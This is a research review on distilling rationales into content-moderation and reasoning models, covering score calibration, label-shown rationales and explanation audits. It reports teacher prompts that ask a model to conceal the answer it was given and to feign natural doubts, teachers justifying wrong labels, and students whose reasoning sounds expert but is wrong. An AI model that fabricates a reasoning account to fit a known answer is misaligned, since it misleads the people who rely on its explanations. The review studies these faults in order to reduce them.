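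A reasoning model's extreme scores needn't matter if it makes few false alarms to begin with. Chegini and colleagues also tested whether models could detect answers that the supplied documents didn't support. With reasoning, QwQ-32B wrongly flagged only 2.4% of good answers to questions about Covid-19, and its recall at a 1% false-alarm rate was 70.6%, compared with 26.6% without reasoning.

### What the comparison leaves open

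The fine-tuned model has the same weights in both modes, so the drop from 40.0% to 13.8% comes from writing the reasoning, not from having trained on it. The model scored 40.0% after training on rationales but without writing any. No version learned from labels alone, so the labels in the same data could also explain the fine-tuned model's gain over the untrained model.

The accuracy advantage of reasoning is also doubtful. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, reasoning raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy from 66.6% to 81.4% but lowered its AUC from 0.950 to 0.921. The direct answers ranked the items better, but the 50% cut-off was in the wrong place for them. A team could probably have closed much of the accuracy gap without reasoning by moving the cut-off.

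The recall figures are also averages over benchmarks that each have their own cut-off, whereas a platform with one stream of posts would need a single cut-off. The limit allows as few as three false alarms on a benchmark, so a handful of items can change the result.

Na came closer to a comparison of training methods. An encoder with 395 million parameters, trained on the labels in GuardReasoner's data, had a recall of 44.8% at a 1% false-alarm rate, while a reasoning guard trained on the same data had 10.1%. But the two models also differ in architecture. Na made a fairer comparison by training the same Llama model both ways, but reported only F1 for it. Nobody appears to have published recall at a 1% false-alarm rate for one moderation model trained once on labels and once on rationales.

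*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports an extreme form of the same problem in a guard for images and text, where 99.8% of the scores were practically 0 or 1. If many harmless items share the top score, no cut-off can separate them from harmful items with the same score.

Label-only training doesn't guarantee good scores either. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) counts the wrong verdicts that guards give with more than 90% confidence, and finds that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard are among the most accurate guards tested but have less reliable confidence estimates. The paper treats the reliability of these estimates separately from how well a guard ranks items. Halving every score, for example, would make the probabilities wrong but wouldn't change the ranking, so recall at a 1% false-alarm rate would stay the same.

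### Better rationales in document reranking

The missing comparison of training methods is available for a different task, reranking search results. A reranker scores each passage found by a first search for relevance to the query, then sorts the passages by score. Its success depends on the order of the highest scores, as does recall at a strict limit on false alarms.

Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, trained the same Qwen models on about 386,000 examples, with and without DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. On one test set, the 7B label-only model gave 11.4% of passages a score between 0.1 and 0.9, and the reasoning model gave almost none. When its reasoning was disabled, the reasoning model gave 21.4% of passages a score in that range. Disabling the reasoning also made it better at ranking passages but worse at classifying them as relevant or irrelevant.

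In *Beyond Polarization* (August 2026), Chen, Liu and colleagues tested whether better training could remove the problem. They fine-tuned three versions of each of seven Qwen models (0.6 to 32 billion parameters): one on labels alone, one on rationales from DeepSeek-R1 and one on rationales from Gemini 3 Pro. Across three benchmarks, the label-only version scored higher than a rationale version in 41 of 42 comparisons on NDCG@10, which rewards ranking the most relevant passages near the top of the first ten.

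Gemini's rationales were longer and more structured, and human annotators preferred them to DeepSeek's in 70% of 200 sampled cases. Yet the students trained on them ranked passages better than DeepSeek's students in only 7 of 21 comparisons. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, for example, NDCG@10 on one benchmark was 69.9 for labels alone, 66.8 with DeepSeek's rationales and 65.7 with Gemini's. (Annotators may prefer a rationale for its clarity, so this isn't quite a test of more accurate reasoning.)

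Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts didn't eliminate the gap either. It raised the reasoning models' classification accuracy to the level of the label-only models in eight of nine comparisons, but the reasoning models still ranked passages worse in all nine, by 0.3 to 3.7 points.

Chen and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give its label, write a rationale and give the label again. NDCG@10 was 72.7 when they ranked passages by the score of the first label and 68.2 when they used the second. They conclude that writing a rationale before the label weakens the ranking signal. But the model can copy its first label when it writes the second, which would make the second score extreme whatever the rationale contained.

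Their heuristic explanation for the gap is that text can't carry all the fine distinctions in a model's hidden state. This can't be strictly true of these models, which still have the original passage as input when they give the final label. The result is still a warning for moderation, because the gap persisted with larger models, more data and rationales that people preferred. The gap may be smaller in moderation, since passages differ in degree of relevance while most safety benchmarks have only two labels.

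### Formats that keep a usable score

Training on labels alone is the simplest solution, but it gives up the explanation and any help that reasoning provides with custom policies.

Label-first training also avoids the problem, because the operator can take the score before the student writes its reason. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the first label ranked passages about as well as a model trained on labels alone. However, the reasoning can't correct a verdict that comes before it.

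When rationales are used only in training, the operator also loses the readable reason and needs to choose carefully which output's probability to use as the score. In DT-Guard, Liu and colleagues put an intent label before the verdict. This label nearly determines the verdict, so the verdict's probability is likely to be close to 0 or 1 even without a written rationale. The intent label's probability would probably make a better score.

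An operator who wants the reasoning to count can average the scores from both modes. If the reasoning score is always close to 0 or 1 and the direct score is $d$, a flagged item gets about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + d)$$

The reasoning then sorts items into two groups, and the direct score orders them within each group. For the five general-purpose models that Chegini and colleagues prompted, this average had a recall at a 1% false-alarm rate that was either at most about three points below that of the direct answers or slightly above it. Its accuracy was at most a point below the better mode's. It takes slightly more compute than reasoning alone on every item.

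Changing the prompt takes fewer resources but helps less. Chegini and colleagues told QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain. With reasoning, its recall on ToxicChat at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 21.5% to 40.1%, still below its recall without reasoning. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number worked worse than using the label's probability, and gave a recall of zero on several benchmarks.

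Na suggests running a label-only guard on everything and sending uncertain cases to a reasoning model or a person. Setting aside the least certain half of the items cut the label-only guard's error rate on the rest from 17.2% to 5.5%. A platform would have to refer far fewer than half its posts to save much money. Harmful posts that the first guard confidently cleared would also never reach the reasoning model.

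## Rationales written to fit a label already known

Many moderation datasets contain rationales written by a model that had the correct label in its prompt. GPT-4o wrote them for GuardReasoner, DeepSeek-R1 for NVIDIA's guards, and Ministral for the Fiddler AI experiment. Developers like this method because it produces a plausible rationale for every post on the first attempt, including difficult posts where the model might otherwise pick the wrong label and have its rationale discarded.

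The teacher will probably justify a wrong label as readily as a correct one. Suppose an annotator mistakenly marks a post "unsafe" because it quotes a slur. A teacher that hasn't seen the label might call the post safe, which would expose the mistake, but a teacher that has seen it is likely to find a reason for it. The student then trains on both the wrong label and a rationale supporting it.

Some prompts tell the teacher to conceal the answer it was given, or the fact that it was given one. The prompt in *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* (2025) gives Gemini 2.5 Flash the correct label and asks for a justification of two to five sentences that doesn't contain "yes", "no", "true" or "false". A prompt in *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026) asks for reasoning that reads as if the teacher were solving the question from scratch, with natural-looking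 doubts and corrections. NVIDIA's search for phrases that gave away the label had a similar purpose.

### Arguing for a wrong answer

In *One Student, Many Teachers*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how often a teacher adopts a wrong answer it is given. Their teacher normally receives the correct option for a multiple-choice question. When they replaced it with a random wrong option, the teacher's final answer matched the replacement on 26 of 44 science questions (59.1%) and 25 of 40 biology questions (62.5%).

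Some matches would happen anyway. If a teacher has accuracy $a$ on questions with $C$ options and spreads its mistakes evenly, it picks a given wrong option with probability

$$\frac{1-a}{C-1}$$

which came to about 13% in science and 14% in biology. In one example, the researchers replaced the correct option, C, with A, and the teacher explained why A was right and why that ruled out the other three.

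The samples are small, with a margin of error of about 15 points either way, and the teacher has only 1.7 billion parameters. A larger model might flag more of the wrong answers, but it might also write more convincing rationales for the ones it misses. Content policies are more open to interpretation than biology questions, so moderation teachers could be easier to lead into justifying a wrong label. A team could check this by flipping the labels on a few hundred posts and counting how often its teacher flags the flipped labels as wrong.

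Ma and Zhu's team also trained partly on rationales written by a model that had been shown the label. The explanations in the original biology examples only repeated which option was correct, so the researchers gave a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters the verified answers and asked it for the reasoning. They point out that this reasoning is bound to be consistent with the answer, but a good defence of a wrong answer would also be consistent with that answer.

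### The same problems with and without the answer

The best measurement of what the shown answer costs comes from mathematics. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, compared two otherwise identical pipelines:

1. Qwen3-8B writes worked solutions under two prompts. One prompt contains only the problem, and the other adds the correct answer and asks for reasoning that arrives at it.
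2. The researchers keep solutions that end in the correct answer, for the 935 problems solved under both prompts.
3. They train one copy of Qwen3-8B on each set of solutions, with the same settings.

On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the copy trained on answer-blind solutions scored 95.1% and the copy trained on answer-shown solutions scored 78.9%, averaged over three training runs. The 16.2-point gap hardly varied between runs. The model scored 95.2% before training, so training on answer-blind solutions barely changed its score, while training on answer-shown solutions lowered it by 16.3 points.

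Answer-shown solutions are shorter, but length doesn't explain the gap. When Lee and colleagues cut the answer-blind solutions to the same lengths, the student still scored 95.0%. The gap grew with difficulty, from zero points on the easiest MATH-500 problems to 20 points on the two hardest levels and 27 points on 60 olympiad problems.

The answer-shown student did worse partly because it failed to finish some problems. It gave no usable answer to 7.4% of the problems, compared with 0.4% for the other student. On problems that both finished, it still scored 9.5 points lower.

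In theory, seeing the answer needn't do any harm. If a teacher reasons without the answer $y$ and the trainer keeps only the rationales that reach it, those rationales $r$ for a problem $x$ follow the distribution

$$P(r \mid x, y) = \frac{P(r \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, r)}{P(y \mid x)}$$

A teacher that saw $y$ and faithfully reconstructed how it would have found it would write rationales with the same distribution. A language model instead follows the instruction in its prompt, and here the instruction was to reach the answer. Lee and colleagues tested this by keeping the answer visible and changing only the instruction:

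| Prompt for the teacher | Student's score on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Answer hidden | 95.1% |
| Answer shown, with a request to reach it | 78.9% |
| Answer shown, with an instruction to derive it first and state it only at the end | 90.7% |
| Answer shown, two neutral instructions | 93.7% and 94.3% |

The derive-first instruction recovered 11.8 of the 16.2 points, or about 73% (the paper rounds this down to two-thirds). The neutral instructions recovered over 90%. Asking the teacher to reason towards a known answer therefore caused most of the loss, while letting it see the answer caused only about a point.

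### Solutions that state the answer early

A solution written towards a known answer often gives that answer near the start. Qwen3-8B stated it in the first fifth of its reasoning in 47.4% of the answer-shown solutions and 26.6% of the answer-blind ones. To see whether these early statements mattered, Lee and colleagues split the 935 answer-shown solutions and trained a student on each part. As controls, they trained two more students on the answer-blind solutions to the same problems:

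| Problems | Answer-shown solutions | Answer-blind solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 438 whose answer-shown solution gives the answer early | 64.2% | 94.0% |
| 497 whose answer-shown solution gives it later or never | 86.2% | 94.8% |

The early group dropped 29.8 points against its control, and the late group dropped 8.6. The difference between the two drops averaged 16.9 points over three runs.

The researchers then took each of the 438 early solutions and deleted the line that first states the answer. That line makes up about 1.4% of a typical solution, yet deleting it raised the student's score from 64.2% to 88.8%. This suggests that removing a stated label from a rationale may help after all, although the score was still about 5 points below the answer-blind student's.

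But an early answer isn't always harmful. The answer-blind solutions to those 438 problems also state the answer early 48.9% of the time, and the student trained on them did fine. A number such as 2 can appear early by coincidence, or the model may find the answer quickly and then check it. An early answer probably does harm when the model did no work to reach it.

### Eight models

Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with seven more models, each trained on its own solutions. In the table, the last column gives the increase, in percentage points, in solutions that state the answer early once the model can see it:

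| Model | Before training | Answer-blind | Answer-shown | Gap | Increase in early answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 92.6 | 89.6 | 59.8 | 29.8 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.0 | 94.0 | 64.8 | 29.2 | 26.6 |
| Nemotron 8B | 95.4 | 92.2 | 74.6 | 17.6 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.2 | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 | 20.8 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 94.4 | 94.8 | 82.6 | 12.2 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 14B | 88.2 | 92.2 | 83.4 | 8.8 | 9.3 |
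| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 7B | 79.6 | 89.7 | 82.4 | 7.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B | 77.8 | 65.8 | 64.6 | 1.2 | −0.2 |

The last two columns are strongly correlated (0.96), so a team can estimate the damage from a sample of a teacher's solutions before training a student. Lee and colleagues predicted the gap for four of the models in advance and were off by 0.2 to 5.4 points. Six of the eight rows come from single training runs. The researchers excluded a ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, because both its versions fell below 5%.

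The damage also occurs when one model trains on another's solutions, as in distillation. Solutions that Nemotron and GLM wrote after being shown the answer lowered a Qwen3-8B student's score by 14.8 and 10.2 points, respectively. With Qwen3-8B as the teacher and the 1.7B model as the student, the average drop was 6.9 points, but single runs ranged from −0.2 to 16.8.

The 7B DeepSeek model in the table rose from 79.6% to 82.4% with answer-shown solutions and to 89.7% with answer-blind ones. A researcher who compared only the first two numbers would conclude that label-shown rationales help.

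### Where justifying a known answer helped

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) popularised showing a model the answer and training on its justification in *STaR*. They had GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, answer questions with reasoning and then trained it on the rationales that led to correct answers. For questions it got wrong, they added the correct answer to the prompt as a hint, asked for a new rationale, and removed the hint before training. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-choice questions, the model scored 60.0% when trained on answers alone, 68.8% when trained on its own successful rationales, and 72.5% when the hinted rationales were added.

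On grade-school mathematics, the hints raised the score only from 10.1% to 10.7%, but they supplied rationales for just 0.5% of the training problems, so this result barely tests them. The larger gain on commonsense questions shows that a justification can be better than having no example for a difficult question, but not that it is as good as a rationale written for the same question without seeing the answer.

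Lee and colleagues found that adding hinted solutions for problems a model had failed, as in STaR, lowered the scores of newer models. Qwen3-8B fell from 95.2% to 91.2%, and the 7B DeepSeek model fell from 92.2% to 90.7%. GPT-J, the model used in STaR, could hardly reason before training, so it had little reasoning ability to lose. Many small moderation students are probably closer to GPT-J in this respect than to Qwen3-8B.

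Other researchers deliberately give the teacher the answer. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) argues that human teachers also know the solution and can concentrate on explaining it well. Its teacher models receive both the question and the solution, and their reward depends on how well a student model understands the explanation. This differs from asking an ordinary model for any reasoning that reaches the correct answer.

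The moderation results are also mostly positive. Label-shown rationales came with higher scores on custom policies for NVIDIA's Llama guard and far less over-flagging in the Fiddler AI experiment. But both studies compared them with labels alone, and neither trained the same student on answer-blind rationales. Label-shown rationales may therefore still do worse than a stronger baseline, as they did with the 7B DeepSeek model.

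### How far the result carries over to moderation

The order of label and rationale probably matters most. A rationale-first student and a label-first student learn to produce the same two things in opposite orders:

$$\underbrace{P(r \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, r)}_{\text{rationale-first}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{P(y \mid x)\,P(r \mid x, y)}_{\text{label-first}}$$

A label-first student already has a verdict when it starts its rationale, as the teacher did, so it avoids the mismatch that hurt the mathematics students. A rationale-first student, such as GuardReasoner or NVIDIA's guards, has to reason without the label, even though it learned from rationales written by a teacher that had the label. ThinkGuard's critiques helped when they came after the verdict and hurt when they came before it, which fits the mismatch explanation but could have other causes.

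Students trained to give the label before the explanation can still learn false reasons. They also learn to justify whatever label they have just given, including a wrong one.

Rationales in moderation are also much shorter. The mathematics solutions are typically about 20,000 characters long, while NVIDIA's longest rationales average 15 sentences. Unfinished solutions account for roughly 7 of the 16.2 points lost in mathematics, and a guard that writes one sentence will rarely fail to finish.

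Much of moderation also involves no derivation to skip. "Get out of here, you X" breaks a ban on slurs, and explaining why takes a single observation. The exception for quotations takes more steps, because the classifier has to detect the slur, determine whether the post is quoting someone else, and then apply the exemption. A teacher given the label "safe" can leave out the second step, which is the one the student most needs. The mathematics result is therefore most worrying for the hard cases that make rationales attractive.

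Lee and colleagues found no clear harm on two multiple-choice benchmarks, and they think this is because such questions need little derivation. But their students had trained only on mathematics solutions. The result shows that the damage didn't spread to multiple-choice questions, but the study didn't test training on rationales for such questions written by a teacher who had been shown the answers.

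More direct evidence on judgments comes from *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), which asks models whether an image is persuasive. The researchers had the same teachers write rationales with and without the correct label, then compared the two versions on items the teacher had labelled correctly without being shown the label. The versions scored about 92% on two automatic measures of similarity in meaning, so showing the label may change little on easy items. But the comparison leaves out every item the teacher would have got wrong, where a shown label has to change the argument. Such measures can also give high scores to sentences that differ only in who said what to whom.

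A moderation teacher will sometimes have to justify a wrong label, because annotators disagree about posts and make mistakes. This is much less of a problem in competition mathematics, where anyone can check the answers. Lee and colleagues' experiment doesn't measure the harm from justifying wrong labels.

### Keeping the label away from the teacher

The most obvious remedy is to withhold the label until the teacher has finished. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, do this for models that grade chatbot responses, a task similar to applying a policy. Their teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, writes a list of criteria from the user's instruction alone and then grades two responses separately, with no information about which one people preferred. Liu and Wang then keep only the cases where the preferred response received the higher grade.

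This procedure kept 30,310 of 41,388 cases, or 73.2%. In about three-quarters of the rejected cases, the teacher had graded the other response higher. A moderation team can keep the human label on such items and drop only the rationale, as Zhang and colleagues did in 2023. It can also have someone review the disagreements, since some will be labeling errors.

Withholding the label works less well when there are only two labels, because a teacher with no sound reason is still right half the time. Suppose it reasons soundly about a share $s$ of the items and guesses among $C$ labels on the rest. Among the rationales that pass the check, the share that rest on a guess is

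$$\frac{(1-s)/C}{s + (1-s)/C}$$

With $s = 0.8$, that share is 11% for two labels, 5% for five, and almost zero for a problem whose answer could be any number. Zelikman and colleagues warned in 2022 that yes-or-no decisions produce many poor rationales, and called filtering them an open problem. Rationales written without seeing the answer are therefore safer for mathematics than for moderation, though they still show which items the teacher gets wrong.

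When the teacher keeps getting an item wrong, a trainer who still wants a rationale could show the teacher the label with a derive-first or neutral instruction. Either requires changing only the prompt. The moderation studies above did not test whether these instructions help with content policies.

### Training on wrong rationales as well

CoPeD, a method from Xie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation*, makes use of bad rationales instead of trying to avoid them. For each question it needs one rationale that leads to the correct answer and one that leads to a wrong one. The student then learns two tasks:

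- From the question alone, it writes the correct rationale, the words "the rationale is right" and the answer.
- From the question, the wrong rationale and the words "the rationale is wrong", it writes the correct rationale.

The two tasks count equally. Within the first task, CoPeD also gives more weight to examples that the student finds easy. If the rationale has loss $\mathcal{L}_r$ and the answer $\mathcal{L}_a$, the weight is proportional to

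$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\mathcal{L}_r + \mathcal{L}_a + |\mathcal{L}_r - \mathcal{L}_a|}{\tau}\right) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{2\max(\mathcal{L}_r, \mathcal{L}_a)}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\tau$ controls how much the weights differ. Xie and colleagues describe the last term on the left as a measure of how well the rationale and answer fit together, but the sum simply equals twice the larger loss.

CoPeD averaged 52.9% over five reasoning benchmarks with GPT-3.5 as the teacher and Llama 2 7B as the student. The best competing method averaged 49.9%, and ordinary training on rationales averaged 44.3%. Most of the advantage came from the benchmark that supplied the training questions. With Mistral 7B as the student, CoPeD averaged 61.2%, slightly below the same competing method's 61.6%.

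The students' rationales also improved. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged that 70.2% of them supported the correct answer, compared with 59.3% after ordinary training. The judges checked whether the answer followed from the rationale, so a false rationale could pass.

CoPeD still has the problem of rationales written to fit a known label, because its prompt for correcting a wrong rationale gives the teacher the answer. Some of the "correct" rationales may therefore be justifications of that answer. The students were also about as accurate whether or not they checked their own rationales, and Xie and colleagues conclude that the students can hardly verify them.

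In content moderation, CoPeD would also share the weakness of the 2023 label checks. Its weighting might favour a bad reason such as "contains a slur", because a stock phrase is easy to predict.

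## Correct verdicts with wrong reasons

A model's accuracy can rise while its explanations get worse. Two audits from 2026 each found cases of this, one in guards that judge memes and the other in medical models trained on a teacher's reasoning. A team that keeps every rationale with a correct verdict assumes that a model that judges better also explains better, which was not true in these cases.

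### Two scores for an explanation

In *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) audited guards that read an image with its text, write a rationale and then give a verdict. They used four meme collections: Harm-C (about Covid-19), Harm-P (US politics), MAMI (misogyny) and PrideMM (the LGBTQ+ Pride movement). Annotators had marked each meme as harmful or harmless and recorded why, noting the target of harmful memes in Harm-C and Harm-P, the type of misogyny in MAMI, and the meme's stance in PrideMM.

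The visual evidence score measures whether the guard describes the image correctly. One language model breaks the rationale $r$ into simple visual claims $e_1, \dots, e_n$, and another checks each claim against the image $I$:

$$\text{VES} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(e_i, I)$$

Here $s$ is 1 if the image supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't. A rationale with four claims, one of them unsupported, scores 0.75.

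The safety attribution score measures whether the guard gives the right account of the harm. It averages the rates of three errors and subtracts the result from 1:

$$\text{SAS} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\overline{\mathcal{H}}_{\text{over}} + \overline{\mathcal{H}}_{\text{under}} + \overline{\mathcal{H}}_{\text{mis}}\right)$$

- Over-flagging: the guard flags a harmless meme and invents a harm.
- Under-flagging: the guard passes a harmful meme and explains the harm away.
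- Mis-attribution: the guard correctly flags a harmful meme but names the wrong target, category or stance.

The first two errors require a wrong verdict by definition, so only mis-attribution isolates correct verdicts with wrong reasons. The combined score can therefore fall even if such verdicts remain just as frequent.

The scoring is also more lenient than the definitions suggest. A language model without access to the image decides whether a false alarm counts as over-flagging, and it is instructed to count one only if no reasonable reader could accept the harmful interpretation.

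### Higher accuracy, lower scores

The baseline in the audit is a model that simply reasons step by step before its verdict. These are some of the changes when Wang and colleagues replaced that baseline with a more elaborate method, in per cent:

| Model and method | Dataset | Accuracy | Visual evidence | Safety attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, Thyme | PrideMM | 60.2 → 74.6 | 75.7 → 77.5 | 72.7 → 65.3 |
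| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, Thyme | MAMI | 71.4 → 78.3 | 81.4 → 80.7 | 75.9 → 70.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, U-CoT+ | Harm-C | 66.4 → 72.0 | 73.3 → 63.9 | 80.7 → 84.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B, U-CoT+ | Harm-C | 60.5 → 72.6 | 69.1 → 59.1 | 87.5 → 87.3 |

Thyme trains a model to crop and enlarge parts of the image as it reasons. It raised accuracy but lowered the attribution score on all four datasets. U-CoT+ turns the meme into a written description and reasons from that text, which may be why its visual claims are so often wrong.

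Thyme correctly flagged a meme about Covid-19 for the wrong reason. The harmful content was in the caption, but Thyme zoomed in on a face and a spray bottle, identified the spray as hand sanitizer, and said the meme implied that the sanitizer was a vaccine. A filter that checks only labels would keep this rationale because the verdict was correct.

One drop in the audit depends on a questionable baseline. DeepEyes, another method that inspects parts of the image, appears among the 32B results, where its attribution score on MAMI is 79.1 against a baseline of 89.4. But according to the paper's appendix, the researchers trained DeepEyes from the 7B model, and its score is higher than the 7B baseline of 75.9.

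### Right verdict, wrong target

Wang and colleagues report mis-attribution separately for three newer models, though not for Thyme. Subtracting their scores from 100 gives the share of correctly flagged memes for which the baseline named the wrong target, category or stance:

| Model | Harm-C | Harm-P | MAMI | PrideMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.3% | 27.1% | 16.1% | 45.1% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 21.6% | 19.6% | 8.5% | 33.0% |
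| Qwen3.5 27B | 20.5% | 35.6% | 18.3% | 40.9% |

Even on the easier datasets, about one in six correct flags came with the wrong reason. The figures for PrideMM may be too high because some of the disagreement could come from the scoring. Under the printed instructions, the judge identifies whom the meme targets, but the PrideMM annotation records a stance.

Better accuracy didn't reliably bring better reasons. In the 30 cases where a method raised one of these models' accuracy above the baseline, mis-attribution became more common in 18 and rarer in 12. With Qwen3-VL 32B, U-CoT+ improved accuracy by about six points on both Harm-P and Harm-C, but mis-attribution rose from 19.6% to 37.0% on the first and fell from 21.6% to 7.5% on the second. (A more accurate guard also catches memes that the baseline missed, and these may be harder to explain, so the comparison isn't quite like for like.)

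The audit shows how often a guard can be right for the wrong reason, but it doesn't show that guards inherit bad reasons from a teacher. Most of the methods run an existing model through a fixed procedure, and DeepEyes learns only from rewards. Thyme starts with worked examples that teach it the output format and how to use the image tools, but Wang and colleagues didn't test whether its wrong reasons came from those examples.

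### Rewarding the explanation as well

Wang and colleagues also trained a guard to give better explanations. Their method, TCG-RL, uses reinforcement learning with rewards for the right format, the right verdict and accurate visual claims. Another reward depends on whether image tools help. Before training, the model writes a rationale for each meme without tools. During training, the guard is rewarded if its visual evidence score is clearly higher than that rationale's score, and penalized if it is clearly lower.

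Averaged over the four datasets, the results for the 7B model were:

| Training | Accuracy | Visual evidence | Safety attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 63.7 | 76.7 | 76.5 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 70.4 | 75.4 | 74.6 |
| Thyme | 74.2 | 76.5 | 72.0 |
| TCG-RL without the tool comparison | 72.3 | 86.7 | 79.9 |
| TCG-RL | 74.4 | 96.3 | 81.0 |

Standard reinforcement learning raised accuracy by nearly seven points but slightly lowered both explanation scores. This result is relevant to RSafe because its reward also ignores the quality of the reasoning. Rewarding correct visual claims fixed most of the visual errors without reducing accuracy, so more accurate verdicts don't have to come with worse explanations.

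The guard was trained on essentially the same score used to test it, and it may have learned to make fewer and safer claims. Its attribution score, which matters more for reading a policy, was only 4.5 points above the baseline. Wang and colleagues don't break that gain down by the three errors, so we can't tell whether correct flags came with the right reason more often.

### Medical students that sound like their teacher

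*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* bears more directly on distillation, because it compares a student before and after training on a teacher's reasoning. The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote solutions to questions from the US medical licensing exam, and the student, Qwen3-8B, trained on the solutions that reached the correct answer.

The researchers then had another model, Kimi-K2.6, check the student's reasoning on 1,273 test questions. It saw the question, the correct answer and one step at a time, with instructions to ignore tone and judge only whether the medical content was wrong. The error rates leave out steps that the judge marked as uncertain:

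| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single answer | 72.9% | 76.3% |
| Accuracy, majority of 64 answers | 74.7% | 84.4% |
| Steps with errors, all questions | 30.6% | 50.3% |
| Steps with errors, 784 questions answered correctly both times | 22.1% | 37.5% |
| Steps with errors, judge not given the answer (500 questions) | 28.8% | 46.2% |
| Steps with errors, clinician's blind review of 150 steps | 27.4% | 40.7% |

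The fourth row matters most to anyone who filters rationales by their verdicts. Even on questions the student answered correctly both before and after training, it made many more errors after training. It also wrote less. Over the whole test, correct steps fell from 7,081 to 4,058, while wrong ones rose from 3,117 to 4,113.

The absolute rates depend heavily on the judge. With a second model as judge, the rate rose from 9.7% to 17.3%, and with a third, from 18.2% to 26.0%, so the results don't establish that half of the student's steps are false. The rate rose with every judge, however, and the increase remained when the researchers rewrote each version's steps in the other's style.

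Training improved the answers even as the reasoning deteriorated, mostly by shifting votes between answers that the student was already giving. The majority answer changed from wrong to right on 159 questions, and on 123 of those the correct option had been the student's second most common answer before training. The student can choose the correct option out of four even when some of its claims about symptoms and mechanisms are false.

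The same judge found errors in only 17.3% of the teacher's steps, so copying the teacher's mistakes can't fully explain the student's. The student seems to have learned how an expert's explanation sounds without the knowledge needed to get the content right. Readers get little warning of this, because the student used cautious words such as "may" about as often as before.

### When the reasoning doesn't get worse

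The effect did not appear in every test, which matters for moderation. On school science questions, where the explanation is short and closely tied to the answer, distillation barely changed the step error rate (9.2% before and 8.6% after). Mistral-7B, a weaker student, improved on medical questions, with accuracy rising from 48.6% to 67.6% and step errors falling from 56.5% to 49.1%. The researchers think the risk arises when checking a brief answer leaves most of a long explanation unchecked and the student is capable enough to imitate the teacher's style.

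A moderation verdict is even shorter, so checking it tests even less of the reasoning. On the other hand, a one-sentence rationale leaves little room for error, and many student models used for moderation are small enough to be comparable to Mistral-7B. Identifying plain abuse is probably more like answering the science questions, while applying a policy with several exceptions is probably more like answering the medical ones.

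The medical audit also didn't include a student trained on answers alone. Such a student might reason worse after training too, which would mean the teacher's rationales were not the cause. A student trained on a weaker teacher's solutions had an error rate of 41.1%, so the choice of teacher matters, but this result doesn't replace a comparison with an answers-only student.

*DART* (2026) checks for this kind of split between verdict and rationale during training. The student trains on rationales written with the label shown, and an audit then looks for cases where accuracy has improved but the rationale has become less safe. *DART* repairs those cases with safer rationales. The audit finds 81% of such cases, and 72% of the cases it flags are real. Because it looks for harmful content in the rationale, it would probably miss a politely worded misreading of the policy.

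### More stereotypes after distillation

A student might also pick up bias from a teacher's reasoning. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary chat models. Under neutral instructions, models distilled from a stronger reasoning model gave stereotyped responses 10.50% of the time, compared with 4.91% for the ordinary models. When the instructions encouraged bias without naming a group, the rates were 8.75% and 1.82%.

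The study doesn't separate the effect of the rationales from that of the answers. It scores only the final responses, and the comparison includes no model trained on the same teacher's answers without the reasoning. Models from a different group, fine-tuned on written reasoning, gave stereotyped responses 4.46% of the time under neutral instructions, slightly less than the ordinary models. So training on reasoning doesn't always increase stereotyping, and the distilled models may also have lost some of their earlier safety training. Kini and colleagues say only that the result indicates a teacher can pass on or amplify biased associations.

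### True to the model or true to the policy

An explanation can misstate the policy and still accurately describe how the model decides. Suppose a student model flags every post that contains a slur and outputs the explanation, "The post contains a slur, which the policy bans." This accurately describes how the student decides, but it is wrong about the policy, which exempts quotations. Another student might pass any post that contains the word "report" and output, "The author quotes a slur in order to report it." If the post does quote a slur for that purpose, the explanation applies the policy correctly but misstates why the student passed the post.

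The two audits compare explanations with the content, the annotations or medical fact. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested the other property, whether explanations are true to the model:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers take a similar case from the same dataset, differing in at most two features.
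3. Five other models predict the first model's answer to the similar case, once without its explanation and once with it.

If the explanation reveals how the model decides, the predictions should improve. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

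For example, raising the accuracy of the predictions from 70% to 80% gives a score of one-third. All 18 models that Mayne and colleagues tested had positive scores, from 11% to 37%, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Explanations therefore help predict how a model will behave, and a moderator has reason to give them some weight.

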